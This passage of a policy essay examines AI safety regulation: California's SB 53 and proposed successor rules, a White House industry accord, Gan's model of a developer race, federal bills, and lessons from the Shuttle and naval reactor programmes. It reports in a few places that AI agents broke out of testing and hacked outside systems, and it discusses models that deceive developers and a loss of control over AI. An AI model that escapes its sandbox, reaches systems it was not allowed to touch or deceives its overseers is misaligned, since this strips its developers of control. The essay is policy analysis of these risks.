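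OpenAI didn't have to report any of this under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, but the law excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. KQED reports that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. That may be arguable, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, but anyone claiming that the law required a report would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI.

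The law covers models a company uses internally, but less thoroughly than those it releases. A company's framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. A company has to publish a risk assessment only when it makes a model available to outsiders.

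Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in these duties. A company must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the law doesn't define the word. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. A company can also keep changing an internal model between reports, whereas a released product usually comes in distinct versions.

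They argue that internal models can be more dangerous than public ones. Employees often use versions that comply with any request, and may let these models change the company's code or start training runs. A model that does AI research also affects how soon the next one arrives. If publishing a risk assessment becomes expensive or embarrassing, a developer can put it off by delaying release and using its best model internally, and the law would then shift risk to where outsiders can't see it.

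Some companies already disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, and Anthropic and Meta revealed similar breakouts within days. Anthropic's risk reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any that do large-scale research entirely on their own. This goes further than SB 53, which keeps the state's information about such models secret.

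Voluntary disclosure has been incomplete, though. In a complaint, the attorney general states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company that reveals an incident also risks a lawsuit that a silent rival avoids, a competitive disadvantage that a uniform rule can remove.

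In August, OpenAI urged California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for attacks that could expose another company's confidential information. It had opposed SB 1047 and hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. The request was partly self-interested, since it would subject OpenAI's rivals to a duty that OpenAI was already under pressure to accept. But a company that thought safety required only the legal minimum would have no reason to ask for a higher one. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" The employee still wanted government intervention after OpenAI's training pause, arguing that only the leading companies are in a position to ease off.

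### A minimum set by the state

California may soon stop letting companies choose their own standards. In November 2026, Newsom's administration published recommendations for a much stronger law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

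A state baseline would remove much of the incentive to promise less, because a company couldn't lower the standard by rewriting its framework. It would also bring back the original worry about safety work the rules don't cover. Until then, companies know the state may base its standards on current practice, which gives the leaders some reason to hold back, as in Lutz and colleagues' model.

Of these proposals, the cap on self-improvement is most like the speed limit in the two-developer example. It would restrict only one way of going faster, so developers could still speed up by buying more chips or hiring more engineers. It would also be hard to define. If it applied only when no human was involved, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each design its AI produced.

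California has already passed two laws in preparation for independent testing. Moses explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved organisations that check AI models, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone sues it, so a developer still has a reason to deal with dangers that the auditor missed. A court that gave an audit too much weight could make it the standard for judging AI developers, as Bowblis argued courts had done with minimum staffing levels for nursing homes.

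None of the November recommendations was law at the start of December. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four legislators had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an executive order to help state agencies prepare. The bills would take effect immediately if the legislature passed them in a special session, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent checks, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Any binding standard would also face federal opposition, because the Department of Justice has a task force that targets state AI laws. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

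## The White House accord: safety audits with no limit on speed

While California drafts binding standards, the federal government has relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026).

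Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
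- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The controls must check for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't get into other computer systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's had done at Hugging Face.

The board committee could help with a different problem, which is that executives can ignore internal safety warnings. Such warnings are harder to ignore if they also go to the board. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

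Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. Its text leaves open turning the four layers into law later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Deadlines for hiring, but not for results

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed that by the end of the month they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they plan to put the controls in place, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

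These deadlines cover steps that outsiders can easily check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined a single model. The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor also haven't been fully defined yet, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

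Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so it can make them easy to meet, as it can with its framework under SB 53. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could raise the standards of the weakest company. But they could also do what the oil industry's trade association did, and write standards that almost every operator can easily meet.

The accord doesn't mention how fast companies build their next models. In the earlier example of two developers with ten units each, a rule on covered safety work slowed both down because they took most of the units for the extra work from speed. The accord might slow companies a little for the same reason, if the engineers who build the controls would otherwise be training models. An economic model from November 2026 suggests companies could speed up instead.

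### Gan's model of the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three identical developers through a "takeoff period". It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers (*i*), research that makes models more capable (*x*) and safety research (*s*), so that

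*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

At full speed, a developer spends 50 percent on research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on customers, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving research to 25 percent adds only about four months, for two reasons. Research has diminishing returns, so a developer needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. Computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each stage.

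The catastrophe in the model is an accident or a loss of control over AI. It can start at any of the three developers and destroys the value of all three. Part of the danger comes from having a powerful AI system in use and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the 5 percent level cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been.

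Gan sums the danger over the whole period into a single number, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the main case, a 75 percent probability, corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a developer's chances of winning it without guaranteeing it. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one time in three when all are level. Each developer wants to maximise

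e^(−H) × e^(−*r*T) × (Π*p* + B)

The first term is the chance that the industry avoids a catastrophe. The second term discounts later rewards. T is the month the developer arrives, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. In the last term, Π is the prize, *p* is the developer's chance of winning it, and B is the value of the business it keeps even if it loses.

### What one more month costs

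Gan measures the benefit of slowing down by how much H falls for each month of delay. Call this V, the value of a month. A developer in the race accepts another month of delay only if V is at least

N*r* + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly a month's lead affects who wins, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The formula then gives 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month.

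To see why the hurdle is so high, suppose that one of the three developers delays by a month and the others don't. Its expected rewards lose 0.25 percent of their value because they come later. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth three times the business that each developer keeps whether or not it wins, this lowers its expected rewards by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. But only one developer in three has slowed down, so the industry's danger falls by only a third of V. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, which is the 8.3 percent in the formula.

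A common rule that sets the same research share for every developer removes most of that loss. All three arrive together, so no developer's odds change, and the danger falls by the full V. The only remaining loss is the 0.25 percent from later rewards. A delay that isn't worthwhile for one developer alone can therefore be well worthwhile for all three together, even though Gan counts only the developers' losses, not the public's.

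| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 6 percent figure depends on developers stopping nearly all capability research for almost six years, which a government would find hard to impose. The last row is a more realistic estimate of what a limit on speed might achieve.

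One developer can't lower the risk much by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. A voluntary promise by all three to go slowly wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

### More safety research, faster development

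The accord lets each developer choose its research share, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. But audits might push developers to do more safety work, and Gan calculates what would happen if every developer had to spend more on it.

| Safety share | Research share in the race | Chance of catastrophe in the race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
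| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Developers race faster as safety improves, because an extra month of delay then prevents less harm while the reward for arriving early stays the same. This is risk compensation, which Peltzman expected from drivers with seat belts.

Yet most of the benefit remains. By Gan's formulas, the larger safety share would have cut the chance of catastrophe to about 46 percent if developers had kept research at 50 percent. Faster racing raises it to 53.6 percent, which cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction.

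Gan gets a similar result when safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. If each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same pace. But developers respond by raising research to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the gain. A minimum standard would therefore still make the race safer.

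Gan emphasises the gap between 53.6 percent and the 4.1 percent under a common rule. The 12-month delay is weaker evidence for speed limits, because raising the safety share to 25 percent cuts the danger nearly as much without any rule on pace.

But 25 percent for safety and 75 percent for research leaves nothing for customers. Developers in Gan's model lose nothing they value when they take computing power from customers, because the model leaves customer revenue out of their goals. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less. In the two-developer example, extra safety work slowed development because the units for it could come only from research. Gan's result is closer to the truth if a company would rather serve fewer customers than release its next model later, and the two-developer result is closer if it would rather delay the release.

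The model also treats safety research as a single activity. It can show developers going faster after a rule, but not cutting one kind of safety work to make room for another. An audit isn't safety research, so if a company hires an auditor and changes nothing else, its safety share and the values in the table stay the same.

### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies are judgements rather than measurements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50 percent on research and then chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be if companies behaved this way, without showing that such a contest drives real companies.

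The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. The common rule then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, from 25 percent to about 4 percent, instead of by 69 points.

The share of the gap between a race and a common rule that comes from the contest also depends on how it is calculated. In the main case, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if developers still ignore the danger they impose on each other, but only the last 39 percent if they already take that danger into account. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it drops to 44 percent when the danger at full speed is 25 percent. Without the prize, developers would still go too fast from the industry's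 point of view if each ignored most of the harm it could do to the others.

No value of κ makes developers choose 50 percent if the danger at full speed is below about 12 percent or if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which would put the danger below the model's range. Gan replies that those estimates cover all possible futures, while the model covers only those with a full-speed takeoff, so its figure should be higher. With a slower takeoff of 36 months, a common rule still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent.

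Each developer in the model picks one research share at the start and keeps it, so none can react to falling behind. Real people do seem to react, since players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, which was statistically significant, and by about a quarter in the other, which wasn't. The pattern didn't hold for players who had just played unsafe.

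Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later. If companies behave similarly, one that rushes early could speed up the whole race, an effect that Gan's fixed shares can't capture. A limit on speed would then do more good than the model implies, especially if it came early. But every unsafe move in the experiment was also a faster one, so players couldn't do the required safety work and then go as fast as they liked, as the accord lets companies do.

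### What Congress might require

Several proposals in Congress would give federal safety rules the force of law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the draft includes reporting duties, compulsory outside audits, whistleblower protection and possible civil penalties. It would also override some state AI laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about overseeing frontier developers on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting).

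The accord's most obvious weakness is that a company can ignore it. Audits backed by penalties would fix that, but they wouldn't change the result of Gan's model, because a law that made all four layers of the accord compulsory would still let each developer choose its own speed.

The proposed SAFE AI Act has a somewhat wider reach. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would require developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. States could adopt stronger protections. The government would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

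An emergency power can stop a race that has already produced a dangerous model. It does little to slow developers before then, except by making them worry that they could lose their lead if they go too far.

Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws. The power to block models could slow the race even without a speed limit, because a developer gains little by finishing first if it can't release its model. The AI Futures Project's example includes a stricter version, in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government caps it. The project judges that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Developers would have to slow down whenever their safety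 work fell behind, but the cap would be only as reliable as the assessors' estimates.

A duty of care could also limit how fast companies develop AI. A court might decide that a company was careless because it trained models faster than it could test them. But courts often judge care by what is usual in an industry, as Bowblis found in lawsuits against nursing homes, so they may accept racing as ordinary care if every developer does it.

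### Three ways to limit speed

Gan's common rule fixes the share of computing power that developers may spend on making models more capable. A regulator could in principle check this from a company's records. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a developer with a fixed share still has twice as much for research half a year later. A developer could also go faster in ways the rule doesn't cover, by buying more chips, finding more efficient training methods, or describing some of its research as work for customers.

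A limit on how fast capability may grow would cover every method of increasing it, since the limit applies to the result. But capability is hard to measure. If the limit relied on a set of tests, developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on those tests, or to improve them in ways the tests don't cover. The limit would also have to apply to models that a company uses only internally.

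In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Outsiders can check the wait against a calendar once everyone agrees on what counts as much stronger. The wait also targets the step where progress could accelerate itself. A developer could still release several models that each fell just short of the definition, or use people and older models to prepare the next one during the wait.

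Gan's formulas allow a rough estimate of what a single pause might do. Suppose all three developers stop capability research for two months at the start of takeoff but continue their safety research, and their computing power doesn't grow in the meantime. If they then resume at the same pace as before, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 69 percent. But the extra safety knowledge reduces the danger ahead, so developers have less reason to hold back. With Gan's numbers, they move all the computing power that serves customers into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 76 percent.

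A longer wait is harder for developers to offset, because their resources are limited. After a 12-month wait, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if they keep to their old pace and only about 46 percent if they race as fast as they can. As before, the estimate ignores revenue from customers, so it overstates how hard they would race. But it suggests that limiting one source of speed can lead developers to speed up in other ways.

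Gan also describes a way to slow the race without a limit on speed. If every developer immediately published its findings about how to make models more capable, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up all the others and add to the danger they all face. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. The model also leaves out the harm that terrorists or criminals could do with the published methods, because the only catastrophe it includes is one that AI causes by escaping human control.

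### Objections to a speed limit

Slowing down is useful only if safety knowledge grows in the extra time. If it didn't grow at all, delay would make matters worse in Gan's model, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer without getting better at controlling them. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. The usefulness of a speed limit therefore depends on safety research, including the long-term research that neither the accord nor the European code requires. In the model, half of the safety learning at the 5 percent level happens without any dedicated computing power, which may be too optimistic.

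A national limit would also not bind foreign developers. Gan's model does not include foreign rivals, but its result for one developer that slows down alone suggests that companies outside the rule would probably keep going, perhaps a little more slowly, while the companies inside it fell behind. This objection matters a lot in Washington, where Trump has made American leadership in AI central to his presidency and promised not to "stifle" the technology. It applies less to audits, which take much less of a company's time.

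Developers bound by the rule would have reason to cheat. When everyone obeys, nobody is ahead, so a secret lead is as valuable as it was in the open race. A developer that got a year ahead of two rivals that obeyed would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. The government would need to detect the extra research in time to act before the lead became decisive. Confirming that a company isn't training a model in secret is harder than confirming that it has hired an auditor.

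If companies agreed on a speed limit among themselves, they could also break competition law, which normally forbids rivals from jointly holding back what they sell. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings may already raise such concerns, even though they cover safety standards, not speed. US antitrust authorities judge some joint standard-setting case by case, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this leaves room to treat a standard for research pace differently from an agreement on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. If Congress imposed the limit, the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

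Slower development would also delay medicines and other benefits to the public. Gan's common rule gives customers almost all of the available computing power, but the models they run on it would hardly improve for 69 months. Gan's calculation leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone except the developers. Counting the benefits would favour a faster pace than the common rule, and counting the harm would favour a slower one.

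## One project without rivals: the Space Shuttle, naval reactors and a single AI project

A speed limit such as Gan's common rule slows all the competitors down. A more drastic answer is a single AI project, in which one organisation, national or international, would do all the frontier development within its reach. Nobody could overtake it by skimping on safety work that no rule requires, but it might hurry for other reasons.

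### One project with ten units

In the earlier example, two developers each divided 10 units of staff and computing power between covered safety *a*, uncovered safety *b* and speed *s*. Competing for the prize led each to spend 6 units on speed and 2 on each kind of safety. A single project wins the prize however slowly it goes. Suppose it maximises

*w* ln *s* + 2 ln *a* + 2 ln *b*

where *w* is how much it values speed for any other reason, such as customers who are waiting. The project stops rearranging its units when

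*w*/*s* = 2/*a* = 2/*b*

Speed therefore gets *w*/(*w* + 4) of the total, and the two kinds of safety split the rest evenly.

If *w* is 1, the project spends 2 units on speed and 4 on each kind of safety, even without a rule. But if a foreign rival or a political deadline raises *w* to 6, it spends 6 units on speed and 2 on each kind of safety. A rule requiring 4 units of covered work would then cut uncovered work from 2 units to 1.5, as it did in the race.

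Merging the two developers would also give the project a budget of 20 units. At *w* = 6, it would do twice as much safety work as each of them did, but it would put twice as much into speed too, so it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

A budget cut does the most damage when the schedule stays fixed. Suppose the project with *w* = 1 has promised to keep *s* at 2 and then loses 4 of its 10 units. That leaves 4 units for safety instead of 8, so a 40 percent budget cut halves both kinds of safety work. If a rule also keeps *a* at 4, nothing is left for *b*.

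| Single project | *a* | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, *w* = 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 units, *w* = 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 units, *w* = 6, rule: *a* at least 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 units, *w* = 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 units, *s* fixed at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 units, *s* fixed at 2, rule: *a* at least 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

### The Shuttle's schedule before Challenger

The Space Shuttle, a partly reusable American spacecraft, came close to being a single project without rivals. In 1982, President Ronald Reagan made it the country's main launcher for military and civil missions. Owners of the private satellites it carried could have used Europe's Ariane rocket instead, but no competitor could have put NASA, the US space agency, out of business.

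On 28 January 1986, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that NASA had set itself a schedule it didn't have the resources to meet. One early plan called for a flight every week. By 1985 NASA had lowered its goal to 24 flights a year by 1990, but even the nine flights it made in 1985 strained the programme.

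NASA saved money and time mostly on work whose absence wouldn't be noticed on launch day. The Shuttle's managers asked for $285 million for logistics, including spare parts, and got $83 million less. To get *Challenger* ready, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other Shuttles, and each swap risked damaging something. The savings from postponing purchases didn't last, since putting off $11.2 million of parts in one year would have cost almost three times as much over the next two.

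Crews were also running out of time to train, because the two simulators could prepare them for at most 15 flights a year. Late requests from customers and politicians kept experienced staff busy. Harold Draughon, who managed mission planning, said he should have been working on the rockets that carry satellites to higher orbits, but was instead "working on chicken eggs," referring to an experiment.

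The damage to the O-rings had been getting worse for two years. Engineers had found only one O-ring problem in this type of joint in the first nine flights, but more than half of the flights from the tenth on had one. Nobody analysed the trend, although an official responsible for quality later said that the data "just jumps off the page".

Safety staff should have noticed it, but there were too few of them and they had little independence. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the space centres, safety staff often reported to the people whose work they checked. Managers had also dropped a requirement in 1983 to report safety problems to the next level up, partly because they considered the Shuttle operational rather than experimental.

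The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion, according to the Rogers Commission.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed it to launch that day. The pressure came from NASA's own schedule and from the lack of an alternative to the Shuttle. In one recommendation, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission blamed the country's reliance on the Shuttle for "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". The example with ten units leaves out this drawback of a single project. When everyone depends on one project, they are all affected by its delays, so *w* can rise because there is no rival.

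### Columbia, after the Soviet rival had gone

The loss of *Columbia* in 2003 is a cleaner test because by then the Shuttle no longer launched private satellites, and the Soviet Union had collapsed more than a decade earlier. During the launch in January, a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

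The end of the space race did not let NASA catch up on safety work in the 1990s, because the race had also been the main political reason for funding human space flight, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains. NASA kept its ambitions and began building a space station without the budget increases it wanted. The Shuttle programme lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from what was left to pay for cost overruns on the station. The Shuttle still had to keep to its launch schedule so, as in the example, much of the loss fell on safety. In 2000, NASA presented Congress with a list of safety upgrades, then rejected or postponed nearly all of them. It also cut the number of compulsory inspections by more than half.

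By contrast, the Rogers Commission described the safety work of the Apollo moon programme as thorough, with several overlapping checks, even though NASA was then racing the Soviet Union. Apollo still had a fatal accident, a fire that killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. The programme also had a lot of money, which can offset the effect of hurrying. In the example, a hurried project (*w* = 6) with 30 units spends 6 on each kind of safety, more than an unhurried project (*w* = 1) with 10 units does. A rival can therefore make a project safer if the competition leads politicians to give the project more money.

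The Shuttle's managers also faced a deadline to launch Node 2, a section of the space station, by 19 February 2004. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the Board wrote that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" and that managers dismissed doubts about the date. The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while workers all said there was a lot (Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

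The contractors' work shows most clearly how safety work gets neglected when no rule covers it. From 2001, the programme no longer required Boeing to analyse dangers to the Shuttle as a whole, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Boeing then analysed each subsystem separately. A study of the tank or the wing alone could easily miss the danger of foam falling off the tank and hitting the wing. Boeing stopped doing the work its customer no longer required, even though no competitor forced it to.

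Engineers studying the foam strike wanted photographs of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but managers refused. The Board found that the managers had decided the strike was only a maintenance problem long before the analysis began. They spent at least as much time making sure people followed the proper procedures as finding out why the engineers wanted photographs. Foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years without causing a disaster. Complacency explains the refusal better than the schedule does, and removing competitors would not fix that.

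### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme had no commercial rival either. According to the Board, its ships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident by 2003. As with the civilian plants, a clean record of that length doesn't prove the risk was tiny.

The Navy and the Department of Energy jointly run Naval Reactors, an organisation responsible for the Navy's reactors from research and design to disposal. The fleet operates the reactors day to day, but an independent division of Naval Reactors sets the limits within which it must operate them.

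The naval reactor programme had a good safety record even though, for most of its history, it was part of a contest with the Soviet navy. The Shuttle programme lost *Columbia* after its rival had disappeared. Having a foreign rival therefore can't explain why their safety records differ.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points to who controls the safety requirements in the Navy's programmes. A separate technical authority controls the technical requirements and the power to waive them. The managers responsible for cost and schedule control neither these nor the funding for safety matters.

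SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding, works in a similar way. The Navy started it two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. A manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that checks compliance. The Navy also restricted a submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed a new certification, so a delay in the safety work kept those limits on its operators for longer.

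At NASA, the Shuttle's managers had to balance cost, schedule and safety themselves. They bought safety services from the space centres, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the programmes they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. The official's duties included giving an independent assessment of their own activities.

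NASA was warned about this repeatedly before the Columbia accident. The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 1990, Congress's audit agency found that safety offices at the centres still got most of their money from the work they oversaw. A task force in 2002 suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight. After the accident, Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Board, also concluded that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

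In the example, suppose that an independent authority gets 8 units for safety work and gains nothing from speed. It would divide the units evenly between *a* and *b*, however high *w* was. A rule that covers only *a* can't ensure that split. If the authority also writes the requirements, it can add one when it discovers a new danger. But somebody has to guarantee its 8 units, and SUBSAFE was relatively safe from budget pressure, while the Shuttle never was.

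The Navy also worked harder than NASA to hear bad news. Naval Reactors encouraged dissenting opinions, and if nobody dissented, management had to look for weaknesses itself. Its director served for at least eight years. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of the *Challenger* accident. NASA didn't use *Challenger* or any of its other past accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

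The Board chose organisations with good records, so its comparison can't show how often the same structure has failed. Shuttles also operated with extremely thin safety margins, and a more independent authority might still have lost one. The Board studied a third organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force before launch and is free from schedule and cost pressure. The Board gives a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these launches and 14.6 percent for commercial ones. Differences in the rockets or their cargo could explain part of that gap, but it fits the Board's explanation. A single owner doesn't seem essential to safety, since American civilian nuclear plants have many owners and have also avoided a meltdown since 1979.

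### More firms, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model what would happen to AI developers if there were fewer of them, which the history of two programmes can't show. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

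They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A much simpler model than theirs shows why. Suppose that *N* equal firms share the pool and that each firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed. If a firm wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed, and a catastrophe destroys the prize. Each firm then spends

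(*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1)

of its resources on speed. That is 33 percent with two firms, 40 percent with three, 44 percent with five and 47 percent with ten. A firm in a crowded race gains more from speed because it starts with a smaller chance of winning, while its own caution does little to protect the prize if another firm wins.

In this simple model, merging ten firms into five lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from the final merger, from two firms to one, because a single firm would spend almost nothing on speed. That follows only because the model includes no reason to hurry other than competition, which amounts to assuming that *w* is zero.

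Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose that the winner gains 200 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 100 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. With two equal firms, each expects to gain 60 from winning and lose 40 from catastrophe, so it comes out 20 ahead. With four, the expected gain falls to 30, so each comes out 10 behind. But a firm that quit would still expect to lose 40, because another firm could cause a catastrophe, so all four keep racing.

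Dziuda gave UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, the same explanation of why firms would race towards a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using methods from finance and calls the conditions that produce such a race the "suicide region".

Consolidation improves welfare in some but not all of the conditions that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study, partly because the effect of extra resources on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because firms use some of the resources for safety, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government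 that handed out computing power while there were still too many firms could increase the risk of catastrophe.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition can also affect when a firm releases a finished AI system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare a single firm with two competing firms. In their model, a firm can release its system immediately, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe, or run private tests first and decide later. The tests never flag a safe system as dangerous, but they may miss a dangerous one.

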